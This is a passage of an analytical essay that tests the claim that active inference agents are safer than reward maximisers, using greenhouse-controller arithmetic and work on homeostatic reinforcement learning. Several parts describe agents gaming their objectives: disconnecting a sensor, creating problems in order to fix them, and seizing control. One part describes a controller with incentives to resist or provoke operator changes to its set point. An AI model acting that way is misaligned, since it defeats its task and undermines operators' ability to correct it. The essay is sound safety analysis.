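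Their objection that the theory is empty is weaker in engineering than in psychology. A psychologist who infers preferences from behaviour can always find some that fit. An engineer chooses the preferences before switching the agent on, so the engineer's prediction of what it will do can be wrong. But that prediction depends on which preferences the engineer chose, so minimising surprise cannot by itself make an agent safe.

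### Curiosity as a way out

Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, rely instead on planning. Leaving the room raises prediction error for a while, but an agent that learns about the world can predict it better later. An agent that plans therefore minimises expected free energy, and leaves the room because doing so has epistemic value. They say the approach yields testable predictions, for example about where people move their eyes. They regard the free energy principle itself as a framework for producing hypotheses, and say that no experiment could prove or falsify it.

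This gives the agent a reason to leave even without a special dislike of darkness. Sun and Firestone doubt that this reason explains much of human life. People replay favourite songs and reread familiar poems, with little benefit to their future predictions. A terminally ill patient may take an exciting trip with hardly any future left to predict. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry reading in detail. Sun and Firestone also complain that the reply never specifies how far ahead people plan, whether a day or a lifetime, so it can accommodate almost any result.

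The last complaint does not apply to a machine whose designer has set the planning horizon, as EcoNet's designers did. A machine's behaviour once it has finished learning matters more. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) describes an agent that has no preferences about outcomes. It seeks information about how its surroundings work and is penalised for actions whose results are unpredictable, a penalty that Furutanpey and Dustdar added to the usual equation. The agent explores while there is still something to learn. Once it understands a region, it has no more information to gain there, and the penalty leads it to choose the most predictable actions.

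An agent like this leaves the dark room to learn, but it may later settle somewhere equally predictable. Without preferences, it also has no reason to avoid experiments that cause damage. In the greenhouse, it might open the vents in January to find out how quickly the temperature falls.

### The greenhouse controller without its preferences

Suppose the greenhouse controller's designer replaces its preference for 95% in range with a record of past readings. If 60 of the last 100 readings were in range, the controller now gives "in range" a probability of 0.6. The heater and the sensor work as before, so heating still keeps the temperature in range with probability 0.9, and idling does so with probability 0.6. Furutanpey and Dustdar describe learners that engineers have trained on a similar principle, with a reward equal to the log probability of the current state under a model of the states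 visited so far.

A controller that only minimises surprise compares the two policies by their expected surprise, the average of −ln C(o), which is the pragmatic value with its sign reversed. If 90 of the last 100 readings were in range, an in-range reading has a surprise of −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105 nats and an out-of-range reading has a surprise of −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.303 nats. The expected surprise is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 0.325 nats for heating and 0.984 nats for idling, so the controller runs the heater and seems to be doing its job.

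Now suppose that somebody unplugged the heater for most of a cold spell, and only 10 of the last 100 readings were in range. The controller now assigns a low probability to in-range readings, so when the heater works again, heating has a higher expected surprise (2.083 nats) than idling (1.424 nats), and the controller idles.

The table compares this controller with one that uses the full expected free energy, which also includes epistemic value. The last row uses the original preferences again.

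| Probability the controller gives "in range" | Expected surprise (heat / idle) | Choice | Expected free energy (heat / idle) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, from its record | 0.325 / 0.984 | Heat | 0.000 / 0.311 | Heat |
| 0.6, from its record | 0.551 / 0.673 | Heat | 0.226 / 0.000 | Idle |
| 0.1, from its record | 2.083 / 1.424 | Idle | 1.758 / 0.751 | Idle |
| 0.95, from its designer | 0.346 / 1.229 | Heat | 0.021 / 0.556 | Heat |

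The pure surprise minimiser pursues whichever reading has been more common. After the cold spell, most of its past readings are out of range, so it idles. Idling still keeps the greenhouse in range 60% of the time, so in-range readings become the majority after about 400 further steps on average, and the controller starts heating again. In a harder winter, when idling keeps the greenhouse in range only 20% of the time, in-range readings remain the minority, and the controller leaves a working heater off until the weather changes.

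Epistemic value makes the problem worse when the controller's record is 60% in range. A pure surprise minimiser would heat, but the curious controller idles because idling gives more informative readings. Its curiosity persists because it can never be certain of the next reading. Once idle, it tends to stay idle, since idling produces readings that match its record and it would heat only if that record were more than about 76% in range.

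Suppose the controller can also create the equivalent of a dark room by disconnecting its sensor, which then always reads "out of range". After the cold spell, that reading has a surprise of 0.105 nats, compared with 1.424 nats for idling, and its surprise falls towards zero as the reading repeats. The pure surprise minimiser would therefore disconnect the sensor and learn nothing more about the greenhouse.

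With the designer's preferences, the controller runs the heater regardless of recent weather. Those preferences make the controller useful, but they also determine the harm it could do, since it would hold a wrong temperature range just as reliably.

### Harmless or useful

A pure surprise minimiser with a dark room available would probably do little damage if nobody depended on it. But in the greenhouse, doing nothing kills the plants. The agent may also have no dark room, and in noisy surroundings it could lower its surprise by taking control, like the text predictor in Kiefer's aside. Staying in one state can also be disruptive. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies the idea of a dark room to any state in which an AI agent earns so much reward that it tries to stay there. His example is a laundry robot that is rewarded for washing dirty clothes, so it dirties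 clean ones to wash them again.

Wen's argument relies on two different agents, one that is cautious because it keeps its world predictable and one that is useful because it has goals. His puzzle-solving agent prefers to satisfy every test case, so it treats an unsolved puzzle as a surprising state and acts to change it. For an agent that preferred to own all the computers in a building, not owning them would be surprising in the same way, and it would act to get them. Both agents minimise surprise, and the second is more dangerous only because of its preferences. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) makes the underlying point. If an agent has no preferences, free energy is at its minimum when the agent's beliefs fit the world well. If it has preferences, the minimum also depends on whether it gets the observations it prefers.

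People would leave the Homeostatic Room, which is a problem for a theory of human behaviour. But an agent that stayed would be ideal for the safety argument, whose second premise is that an agent inside its preferred range seeks nothing more. A controller that regulates only temperature might well stay. Friston and his co-authors, however, want agents with many preferences and a strong curiosity about people, and proponents add these same features to explain why anyone would leave.

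## Prior preferences compared with reward functions

The first premise of the safety argument is that prior preferences differ in kind from rewards. If they do not, whatever makes reward maximisers dangerous could make active inference agents dangerous too. We can test this premise fairly exactly, because one formula converts a reward function into a preference distribution and another converts it back.

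### Translating between rewards and preferences

Suppose a designer has chosen a reward r(o) for each of a finite number of observations. Take the exponential of each reward and divide by the sum of all the exponentials:

C(o) = exp(r(o)) / Σ exp(r(o′)).

The results are positive and add up to 1, so they form a preference distribution, and observations with higher rewards get higher probabilities. To go back, take the logarithm:

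r(o) = ln C(o).

This recovers the original rewards minus a constant. The constant is the same for every observation, so it doesn't affect the ranking of policies of equal length, but it can matter if the agent can end its task early. Log probabilities are never positive, so an agent that added them up as rewards would have an incentive to stop as soon as possible.

The greenhouse controller's preferences of 0.95 for "in range" and 0.05 for "out of range" translate into rewards of −0.051 and −2.996 per step. Conversely, a reward of 1 for each step in range and 0 otherwise translates into a preference of about 0.73 for "in range".

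The translation also requires choosing a scale for the rewards. Doubling every reward doesn't change what a reward maximiser does, but it raises the controller's preference for "in range" from 0.73 to 0.88, which may change what an active inference agent does. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* therefore multiplies the reward by a factor β before taking the exponential. A β near zero makes the agent almost indifferent between outcomes, while a very large β puts nearly all the probability on the outcomes with the highest reward.

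Some reward functions depend on the agent's action as well as the resulting state. The same paper redefines the state to include the previous state and action, so these reward functions can also be translated into prior preferences.

### When an active inference agent maximises reward

Friston is one of the five authors of that paper, which asks when an active inference agent acts exactly as a reward maximiser would. In a fully observed world, expected free energy is the expected surprise of future states under the preferences, minus the entropy of those states:

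G = E[−ln C(s)] − H(s).

If the preferences come from a reward, the first term is −β times the expected reward, plus a constant. As β grows, this term outweighs the entropy, and in the limit the policy with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. Entropy then matters only when policies tie on expected reward, and it favours the one that leaves more future states possible.

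The proof assumes that the agent knows the rewards and the probabilities with which its actions change the world, and that it plans over a finite number of steps. If the agent can't observe the state directly, its inferences about the state must also be exact. Even under these conditions, standard active inference is only guaranteed to choose the best action when it plans one step ahead.

The reason is that the standard form scores fixed sequences of actions. Suppose the afternoon is equally likely to turn hot or cold, and the greenhouse temperature has to be in range by the end of it. The controller can wait a step to see the weather, then run the heater if it is cold or open the vents if it is hot, which always works. It can also start a gentle mixture of both now, which works 60% of the time. The fixed sequences "wait, then heat" and "wait, then open the vents" each work only half the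 time, so a controller that compares fixed sequences chooses the mixture.

Sophisticated inference, a newer form of active inference, plans backwards from the last step. It finds the best action for each kind of weather, calculates that waiting leads to success in both cases, and waits. With a very large β, it maximises reward over any finite number of steps. In practice it makes approximations, so its reward depends on how accurate its inferences are.

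The proof supports Friston's earlier description of reinforcement learning as a special case of active inference, since a designer can build a reward maximiser within the framework by making the agent's preferences sharp enough. At ordinary values of β, the entropy term still affects which policy the agent selects, so the proof does not show that every active inference agent is a reward maximiser.

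### Control as inference

Reinforcement learning has a method called control as inference that closely resembles active inference but starts from a reward function. It treats choosing actions as probabilistic inference. The designer adds a variable to the agent's model that marks each step as optimal or not, and sets the probability of "optimal" to the exponential of the reward. The agent then assumes that every step will be optimal and infers its actions from that assumption.

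*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) compares the two methods in a common notation and finds that they differ mainly in where they encode value. Active inference biases the model's prior over observations towards rewarding ones, whereas control as inference adds a variable for optimality. Both use the exponential of the reward.

That difference has some effect on behaviour. The active inference objective includes expected information gain, so the agent explores where it has something to learn. Control as inference usually includes the entropy of the agent's actions instead, so the agent explores at random. But the two objectives are the same in some cases, such as when the world is fully observed and the active inference agent stores value in its model of how states produce observations instead of in its prior.

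Millidge and colleagues also note that ordinary active inference in a fully observed world is equivalent to KL control, an engineering method that steers a system's predicted behaviour towards a target distribution. They note that it is equivalent to a recent objective called state-marginal matching as well. So even distribution matching, which the safety argument relies on, is not unique to active inference.

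*Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) starts from optimal control with partial observation and derives an equivalent formulation of active inference. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes active inference as a form of control as inference that "does not require an explicit reward function". The paper's notation has no reward function, but its model includes a distribution of preferred future observations, and the logarithm of that distribution can serve as a reward.

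Jeff Beck, who defends the free energy principle and thinks it could help make AI safer, concedes that it and reinforcement learning are more or less equally expressive. Reinforcement learning specifies an agent by a reward function over observations and actions, plus a method of inference. The free energy principle specifies an agent by the long-run distribution of its observations and actions. Beck says that one can recover a unique reward function from that distribution if the agent acts optimally in a fully observed world. Conversely, optimising a reward function produces a distribution, which is unique under mild conditions.

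Beck thinks designers should choose a framework based on what they know. Those who know the reward can use reinforcement learning, while those who have only records of behaviour may do better to start from the distribution. His safety proposal, described in the interview *VAEs Are Energy-Based Models?*, takes goals from observed human behaviour and then changes them slightly.

Preferences can describe the same agents as reward functions, including unsafe ones. This rules out the strongest version of the first premise, that preferences can describe only safe agents. Preferences might still lead designers towards safer agents, just as two programming languages can express the same programs but differ in which mistakes are easy to make. Beck also thinks that any part of any physical system can be described as an optimal reward-based agent. His equivalence is so broad that a designer can't use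 it to predict how a particular controller will behave with the preferences a person would naturally write down.

### A ceiling on preferences

Prior preferences are probabilities, so they must add up to 1. For discrete outcomes, no probability exceeds 1, so no log preference exceeds zero, whereas the definition of a reward sets no upper limit.

If an agent's reward is the number of paperclips that exist, with no upper limit, the designer can't translate it into a preference distribution, because that would require dividing by the sum of exp(0), exp(1), exp(2) and so on, which is infinite. The translation fails even if the reward approaches a cap without reaching it. A reward of 1 − 1/(n + 1) for n paperclips stays below 1, but its exponentials approach 2.72, so their sum is also infinite. In any proper distribution over an unlimited range, the probabilities must approach zero as the number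 of paperclips grows, so an agent with such preferences has a most preferred number and can't always prefer more.

This restriction is mathematically real but offers little protection, because the most preferred number could be a trillion. It also disappears if the range is finite. For counts n from zero to a million, exp(n) divided by its sum is a valid distribution, and it gives a probability of about 0.63 to exactly a million paperclips and 0.23 to one fewer. Any counter in a real machine has a largest value, so a designer could give this preference to an actual agent, and the agent would prefer as many paperclips as it could count.

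Many reward functions have a ceiling as well. The greenhouse reward of 1 or 0 per step never exceeds 1, and a reward function on a finite set of states always has a maximum. If the agent runs indefinitely, designers commonly discount later rewards so that the total stays finite. A designer can therefore set a limit in either framework.

The ceiling of zero also depends on the outcomes being discrete. A preference for a temperature can be a probability density, which may exceed 1. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees peaks at about 4, where the log preference is about 1.4. The area under the curve must still be 1, so the density can't keep rising over an infinite range of temperatures.

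Log preferences have no floor, so they could make an agent more extreme than one with an ordinary bounded reward. An outcome with a preferred probability of one in a million has a log preference of −13.8. If the designer gives an outcome zero probability, every policy with any chance of leading to it has infinite risk. In an uncertain world this may be true of every policy the agent considers, and then the agent can't rank them.

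### Matching and maximising

A reward maximiser always gains by making the best outcome more likely. An agent that minimises risk instead acts to make its forecast match its preferences, including the probability those preferences assign to bad outcomes.

The table applies this to the greenhouse controller with a perfect sensor. The last column covers a reward maximiser whose reward is ln C(o), so the two agents have the same preferences and differ only in how they use them. Lower is better in both columns.

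| Chance of "in range" | Risk (active inference) | Expected surprise (reward maximiser) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.556 | 1.229 |
| 0.90 | 0.021 | 0.346 |
| 0.95 | 0.000 | 0.199 |
| 0.99 | 0.025 | 0.081 |
| 1.00 | 0.051 | 0.051 |

The reward maximiser does best with a heater that never fails, whereas the active inference controller does best with one that fails in one step out of twenty. The controller would even choose a heater that works 90% of the time over one that always works, because any chance of success between about 0.87 and 1 has a lower risk than certain success.

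This looks promising for a safety argument, because a controller that is not aiming for certainty has no use for a backup generator or a lock on the greenhouse door if they would only raise its chance of success from 0.95 to 1. But the restraint is strange, because the controller would also turn down a perfect heater that was free and harmless, for the same reason that the agent of Da Costa and colleagues would tolerate a preferred amount of harm.

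The gap between the two columns is the entropy of the next reading. With a perfect sensor, this is also the information that the controller expects to gain from the reading. At 0.95 the gap is 0.199 nats, which completely cancels the expected surprise. The controller therefore accepts an imperfect result because it is rewarded for information, and without that reward it would favour certainty.

Sensor noise has this effect. Suppose the greenhouse is certain to be in range, but the sensor wrongly reads "out of range" 5% of the time. The predicted readings match the preferences exactly, so the risk is zero. But the readings contain no information about the temperature, and their spread counts as ambiguity, which adds 0.199 nats to the score. If the controller can switch to a perfect sensor, the reading is certain to be "in range", which gives a risk of 0.051 nats and no ambiguity. The controller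 prefers the perfect sensor because its total score is lower.

Matching also disappears if the world is deterministic and the agent knows how it works. Every policy then has one outcome, with no entropy and no information to gain, so the score reduces to −ln C(o), the negative of the reward derived from the preferences. A policy that keeps the greenhouse in range scores 0.051, and one that lets it go out of range scores 2.996. A controller that always takes the lowest-scoring policy will keep the greenhouse in range at every step, as a reward maximiser would.

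This is a problem for anyone who hopes that matching will restrain a capable agent. Suppose gusts of wind push the greenhouse out of range in one step out of twenty, and the controller can't predict them. Using only its heater scores zero, so it would not close a set of shutters that guaranteed success. If it later learns to forecast the gusts, it will expect certain failure on the windy steps unless it closes the shutters, so it will close them every time. Better prediction has turned it from a matcher into a maximiser without changing its preferences. Its restraint came from being unable to predict the gusts, and more capable agents will presumably be better at prediction.

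The decision rule can restore matching. If the controller chooses between certain success and certain failure by drawing from the softmax with an inverse temperature of 1, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, so its choices match its preferences exactly. It chooses success with probability 0.95 and deliberately lets the plants get cold one step in twenty. A reward maximiser that drew its actions from the same softmax would do the same, so this kind of matching doesn't distinguish the two designs either.

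### Hard, soft and shaped preferences

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri studied how the choice of preference distribution affects agents that also have to learn, using a grid experiment. They compared hard and soft preferences, each with and without a series of intermediate goals, which they call goal shaping. The soft preferences favoured squares nearer the goal. They tested ten agents of each of the four types.

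Each agent observed which square it was in but had to learn where its actions led, and it kept no record of the actions it had taken. Each agent ran for 200 episodes of five time steps. The first time step was the starting position, which left exactly the four moves needed to reach the goal.

Agents with hard preferences and goal shaping did best. All ten reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents with soft preferences and shaping took longer to learn, and some occasionally failed even after episode 17. Without shaping, both types improved at first, did much worse around episode 50, and then recovered, with at least 60% of agents reaching the goal in most episodes. The soft agents were at the goal 15% of the time and the hard ones 14.2%, where the maximum possible was 20%. With ten agents of each type, a difference this small may not mean much.

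A drawback of shaping was that the shaped agents settled on one route and learned less about the rest of the grid. Unshaped agents eventually found all six routes, which might help them if one were blocked.

Agents without shaping rated some failing policies highly because these policies sometimes had a lower risk than successful ones. This happened because the agents had seldom tried them. When an agent doesn't know where a policy leads, its forecast is spread over many squares, and such a forecast diverges less from a sharp preference than a confident forecast of the wrong square does.

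This effect can make an agent prefer a policy it knows nothing about to one that reaches the goal. Suppose a hard preference gives probability 0.92 to the goal and 0.01 to each of the other eight squares. A successful policy spends three steps on other squares, at a risk of about 4.6 nats each, and reaches the goal on the fourth, for a total of 13.9. If the agent has no idea where an unfamiliar policy leads, each of its four steps has a risk of only 1.9, for a total of 7.6, so the agent chooses the unfamiliar policy. A reward maximiser that used the same log preferences would choose the successful policy, because it would score that policy at 13.9 and the unfamiliar one at 16.4, where lower is better.

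In the experiment, variational free energy counted against the unfamiliar policies, the agents' decision rule prevented many of the remaining errors, and softer preferences also helped. Torresan and colleagues interpret the low risk of unfamiliar policies as a hidden drive to explore, in addition to the novelty terms meant for that purpose. In a grid, exploring this way wastes a few episodes. It would be more worrying in a greenhouse controller that could try an unfamiliar combination of valves.

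They conclude that specifying a preference distribution "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function in reinforcement learning". Soft and hard preferences correspond to frequent and rare rewards, and goal shaping corresponds to reward shaping, the practice of rewarding intermediate progress. Researchers who apply active inference to larger problems often treat the reward from a reinforcement learning environment as an observation and have the agent prefer high values of it. In those systems, every mistake in the reward carries over into the preferences.

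Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, writes that the preferred distribution represents the states a living system must stay in to survive, but that in computer models it functions much like an ad hoc reward function. He sees the general drive to reduce free energy by gaining information, rather than the preferred distribution, as the distinctive part of active inference.

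### Desires as beliefs

A defender of the first premise might reply that prior preferences differ in kind from rewards, since a prior preference is a kind of belief and a reward is not. Even if that is right, the difference may make the agent less safe, because an agent that treats what it wants as what it expects could fall into wishful thinking.

In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, a 2024 interview, Filan puts the objection in terms of direction of fit, the philosophical distinction between changing a belief to match the world and changing the world to match a desire. If beliefs and desires are both predictions, it is unclear whether the prediction or the world should change, as it was for Sun and Firestone's thirsty woman. Filan imagines predicting that he will see his hand holding a cup. He could reduce the error by picking up the cup, but also by looking at a picture of his hand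 holding one.

Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher sympathetic to active inference, gives much the same answer as Van de Cruys and colleagues, that evolution has fixed some predictions, such as the body's expectation of its own temperature. The literature calls these "fixed priors", a term he considers very unfortunate. He says a static picture of the cup would not fit the rest of a person's model of the world, but a good enough illusion might well succeed. In the rubber hand experiments, people see a fake hand being stroked while they feel the same strokes on their own hidden hand, and they begin to treat the fake hand as theirs.

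Kulveit also accepts part of the complaint. He thinks the theory predicts some wishful thinking by default, so someone who hopes to meet a friend will more easily mistake a stranger's face for the friend's. He counts this in the theory's favour because it could explain many of the biases psychologists have found in people, but wishful thinking is much less attractive in a machine.

The greenhouse example shows why. Suppose the heater has broken in winter, so the true chance of being in range is only 0.2, and a sensor that is right 90% of the time reads "out of range". A controller that starts from the true chance calculates a probability of about 0.03 that the greenhouse is in range. A controller that uses its preference of 0.95 as its prior belief calculates 0.68, and it would need a second "out of range" reading before that probability fell below one half.

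The usual reply is that engineers separate forecasts from preferences, as in the original greenhouse controller. A controller that interprets its sensor using only its forecast can't make the wishful controller's mistake in the same way.

Not every version of active inference separates the agent's preferences from its predictive model. Kiefer points out that specifying a preference distribution independently of the predictive model is common in simulations but "not a deep feature of active inference". In one formulation he describes, the agent's preferences are its ordinary predictive model, averaged over the actions it might take. Millidge and colleagues describe active inference as relying on a biased model that predicts the fulfilment of the agent's preferences, in contrast to control as inference, which strictly separates the model of the world from the goals. Anyone claiming that active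 inference agents avoid wishful thinking therefore has to specify which formulation they mean.

Reinforcement learning also needs a way to keep an agent's goals from distorting its predictions. In control as inference, the agent assumes that it will act optimally and infers which actions it will take. If it can also revise its beliefs about how the world responds to those actions, it may take risks because it infers that they will turn out well. Designers prevent this by requiring those beliefs to agree with the agent's model of the world.

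But the separation weakens the first premise. Once the engineer separates the preferences from the agent's beliefs, the agent has a model that forecasts each policy's outcomes and a separate function that scores those forecasts. A reinforcement learning agent that plans with a model of its environment has the same two parts. The active inference agent may still score information differently, but its preferences are no longer beliefs in any sense that would distinguish them from a reward.

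## Set points and homeostatic reinforcement learning

The second premise of the safety argument is that an agent stops seeking more once it is inside its preferred range. The closest comparison is homeostatic reinforcement learning, whose agents maximise reward but earn it only by bringing an internal variable closer to a set point. If these agents are as easily satisfied as active inference agents are supposed to be, that property comes from having a set point rather than from using active inference.

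### Reward as a return to the set point

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) combines two accounts of animal behaviour by deriving reward from physiological deficits. The first account treats eating and drinking as corrections of a deficit, but a simple correction such as "go and eat" doesn't specify how to find food in an uncertain world. The second, reinforcement learning, explains how an animal learns to find food but assumes that food is rewarding without explaining why.

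The agent's internal state is a list of numbers, one for each variable that its body regulates, such as temperature or blood glucose. Each variable has a set point. The drive D measures how far the whole state is from its set points:

D = (Σ |set point − current value|ⁿ)^(1/m).

The sum runs over the variables, and the constants n and m determine how steeply the drive rises. The reward for an action is the reduction in drive that follows it:

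reward = D(before) − D(after).

Suppose a greenhouse controller works this way, with a set point of 20 degrees, n = 4 and m = 2. With only one variable, the drive is the square of the distance from the set point. When the greenhouse is 4 degrees too cold, the drive is 16. Warming it by 2 degrees reduces the drive to 4, which gives a reward of 12. The next 2 degrees bring it to the set point and give a reward of only 4. A further 2 degrees would overshoot and give a reward of −4.

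The same arithmetic applies to a single large burst of heat. From 4 degrees below the set point, a burst of 4 degrees gives a reward of 16, one of 6 gives 12, one of 8 gives 0 and one of 10 gives −20. Keramati and Gutkin predict that animals value food and water in the same way, so that too large a helping is a punishment. Earlier models that multiply the size of a helping by the animal's level of deprivation predict that a larger helping is always better.

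However long the controller runs, its total reward can't exceed its initial drive (16 in this case), whereas a paperclip maximiser's total reward has no such limit.

### Why maximising this reward keeps the agent close

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises this reward also minimises its deviation from the set point, as long as it discounts the future. Discounting multiplies the reward at each later step by another factor of γ, a number below 1. If D₀ is the initial drive, D₁ the drive after one step and so on, the discounted reward is

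(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after D₀ appears twice, first with a minus sign and then, one step later, with a plus sign and an extra factor of γ. Collecting these pairs gives

discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The last bracket is the discounted sum of deviations. Since D₀ is fixed and 1 − γ is positive, the plan with the highest discounted reward also has the lowest discounted deviation. The published proof covers paths that end at the set point. The same algebra works for an agent that runs forever if its drive stays below some limit.

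The table compares three ways of warming a greenhouse that is 4 degrees too cold, with γ = 0.9.

| Degrees short at each step | Reward without discounting | Discounted reward | Discounted deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 16 | 15.60 | 4.00 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 16 | 14.66 | 13.41 |
| 4, 6, 0 | 16 | 12.40 | 36.00 |

Without discounting, the controller has no reason to avoid the third path, in which the greenhouse first gets colder. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a hill walk in which every climb can be cancelled by a later descent, so only the start and the finish count. They suggest that animals discount future rewards because an animal that didn't could let its body drift into danger.

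Calculating reward this way also stops an agent from gaining reward by causing a problem and then fixing it, as Chen's laundry robot did when it dirtied clean clothes to earn the reward for washing them. If the greenhouse controller let the temperature fall 2 degrees below the set point and then restored it, it would lose 4 and regain 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, for a net loss of 0.4. The controller could gain from doing this if the designer rewarded warming but forgot to penalise cooling.

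### What the agent does at its set point

An agent at its set point has no more reward to collect, but it may still need to act to stay there. Keramati and Gutkin model an experiment in which rats received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The rats' temperature fell sharply on the first day, but the fall gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day they got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Simulated agents that earned reward by reducing drive learned the same response.

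The greenhouse controller would also leave its set point to reduce its total loss. Suppose it is at its set point and expects a frost to lower the temperature by 4 degrees at the next step. If it does nothing, it loses 16 one step later, or 14.4 after discounting. If it first heats the greenhouse to 2 degrees above the set point, it loses 4 immediately. The frost then leaves the greenhouse 2 degrees below the set point, where the drive is still 4, so the controller loses nothing more.

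So the second premise is true of the temperature, since the controller has no incentive to warm the greenhouse further, but it doesn't follow that the controller will stop acting. At the set point, any change in temperature would leave it worse off, possibly by a lot, so a more capable controller might also act to prevent future disturbances.

Another set of simulations tested whether an agent that starts out knowing nothing would wander into dangerous states while learning. The agent began 30 units from its set point and could move one unit up or down at each step. Over a million steps, it never strayed more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 agents that each took 1,500 steps, the largest deviation was 61 units. The agents stayed within bounds because a long run of moves in one direction is unlikely by chance, and each move away from the set point brought a penalty that discouraged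 the next. This result depends heavily on the small steps. If one wrong valve setting could freeze the greenhouse, the controller might freeze it before learning to avoid that setting.

The set point also governs only what the agent can sense. Keramati and Gutkin propose that an animal estimates the value of food from its taste and smell, before digestion changes its internal state. This would explain why thirsty animals learned to press a key that delivered water to their mouths but not one that delivered it to their stomachs. It would also explain the appeal of saccharine, which tastes as though it would relieve hunger but contains no calories. An artificial agent with a poor estimate of its own state could similarly pursue a signal that it has enough of something while the real variable drifts from its set point.

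Their account of overeating shows what happens when a designer adds an ordinary reward to a bounded one. They give very palatable food a bonus T that doesn't depend on hunger. With a squared drive, this is equivalent to raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the size of a helping. A bonus of 4 on helpings of size 1 would raise it by 2. The agent eats too much but still stops, because the penalty for excess eventually outgrows the bonus. A penalty with an upper limit would not provide this protection. If the greenhouse controller lost 2.94 once for leaving its preferred range, however far it went, and gained 1 for each extra degree, it would be ahead after three degrees and would keep heating.

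### Comparison with active inference

Keramati and Gutkin regard their drive as equivalent to surprise. They suppose that evolution has left each species with a characteristic distribution over internal states, and they give it the form

p(state) ∝ exp(−D).

This is the same translation from rewards to preferences as before, with −D as the reward. If D is the squared distance from the set point, the preferences form a bell curve centred on the set point, with a standard deviation of about 0.71 degrees in the greenhouse. Translating the original greenhouse controller's preferences into rewards would give a homeostatic learner about 2.94 for moving into the range, about −2.94 for moving out, and zero for staying in range.

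The two designs therefore share a target, but they differ in how they evaluate a plan.

| | Homeostatic reinforcement learning | Active inference |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A set point for each variable | A distribution over observations or states |
| Cost of an outcome | Drive | Surprise under the preferences |
| Score of a plan | Discounted sum of drive reductions | Expected free energy, usually summed over steps |
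| Value of information | Only what it adds to later reward | An epistemic value of its own |
| Hidden states | The basic model has none | The agent infers them from observations |

Suppose one heater brings the greenhouse exactly to its set point and another is equally likely to leave it 2 degrees too warm or too cold. The average temperature is the same, but the expected drive is 0 for the first and 4 for the second, so a homeostatic learner always chooses the first. In simulations, Keramati and Gutkin's agent likewise learned to avoid the riskier of two places with the same average outcome. An active inference agent would not always make the safer choice, because matching a distribution can mean accepting some spread.

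They also note that reward is redundant in the free energy theory, whereas their agent can reach its set point only by calculating a reward. Free energy agents usually rely on approximate Bayesian inference, while theirs is limited by its learning algorithm. They leave open how to extend their theory to rewards that aren't tied to a regulatory system, such as companionship or novelty.

Later work has kept the connection between the two theories. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends Keramati and Gutkin's theory to how the brain adjusts learned values to bodily needs, and interprets both learning and the choice of actions as minimising surprise. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* uses the standard reinforcement learning objective, a discounted sum of rewards. The same set point can therefore be used in a theory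 of surprise minimisation or in an ordinary reward maximiser.

### The case for several bounded objectives

The independent researcher Roland Pihlakas has made a safety case for set points that does not rely on active inference. Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argues that a powerful agent should have several bounded objectives at once, and that too much should count against it just as too little does. He suggests a reward of the form

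reward = −Σ wᵢ(targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²,

where the weights wᵢ express how important each objective is.

Squaring the shortfalls gives the agent a reason to balance its objectives. Suppose the greenhouse is 6 units short of both heat and water, and the controller has enough energy to supply 6 units in total. If it minimises the sum of the shortfalls, 6 units will be missing however it divides the energy, and it would put all the energy into heat if heat took slightly less energy per unit than water. With equal weights and squared shortfalls, supplying only heat leaves a penalty of 36, while dividing the energy equally leaves a penalty of 9 + 9 = 18.

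With Keramati and Gutkin's drive, one unmet need can reduce the reward for satisfying another. With n = 4 and m = 2, warming the greenhouse from 4 degrees short to 2 degrees short gives a reward of 12 if the soil is moist enough, but about 6.1 if moisture is also 4 units short. In Pihlakas's simple sum, the reward is 12 in both cases.

His second argument is that a bounded agent can finish a task. Asked for 100 paperclips, it makes about 100 and then stays idle if its other objectives are in a satisfactory state. The formula doesn't guarantee this. A controller whose greenhouse is 0.1 degrees below its set point can still gain a reward of 0.01, so it will keep making tiny adjustments unless acting carries a penalty or the designer makes the reward flat within a range around the set point.

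Pihlakas also expects bounded objectives to lower the stakes, since an agent near its targets has little to gain from extreme measures. But with squared penalties, the stakes are high when the agent is far from its targets. One degree of warming raises the reward by 3 for a controller that is 2 degrees short and by 19 for one that is 10 degrees short. Like log preferences, the reward has an upper bound but no lower bound. Pihlakas warns that an objective the agent can never satisfy could take up all its attention, and that the agent may have to abandon such an objective. In a hard winter, for example, the controller might divert every resource to a heater that can't reach 20 degrees.

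The claim about interruption is the least secure. Pihlakas says that a homeostatic agent assumes its set points may change, so it has little reason to plan far ahead or to resist new ones. But having a set point doesn't make an agent assume that it may change. Suppose the operator plans to raise the greenhouse's set point from 20 to 25 degrees. If the controller judges the future by its present set point, it predicts a deviation of 5 degrees, with a drive of 25, and has a reason to prevent the change. If it will adopt the new set point, the designer has to decide how to treat the sudden increase in drive. The controller still has a reason to prevent the change if the increase counts as a loss, but if the increase is ignored, it has a reason to provoke such changes, because it could gain a reward of 25 each time by correcting the deviation. Pihlakas wants an agent that neither resists changes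 nor causes them, and says that the details still need work.

He suggests adding objectives such as being agreeable and not harming the operators. These might help, but a designer could add them to any agent. He thinks safety objectives need limits too, since an agent whose objective was to be completely certain it was safe might use enormous resources on checking.

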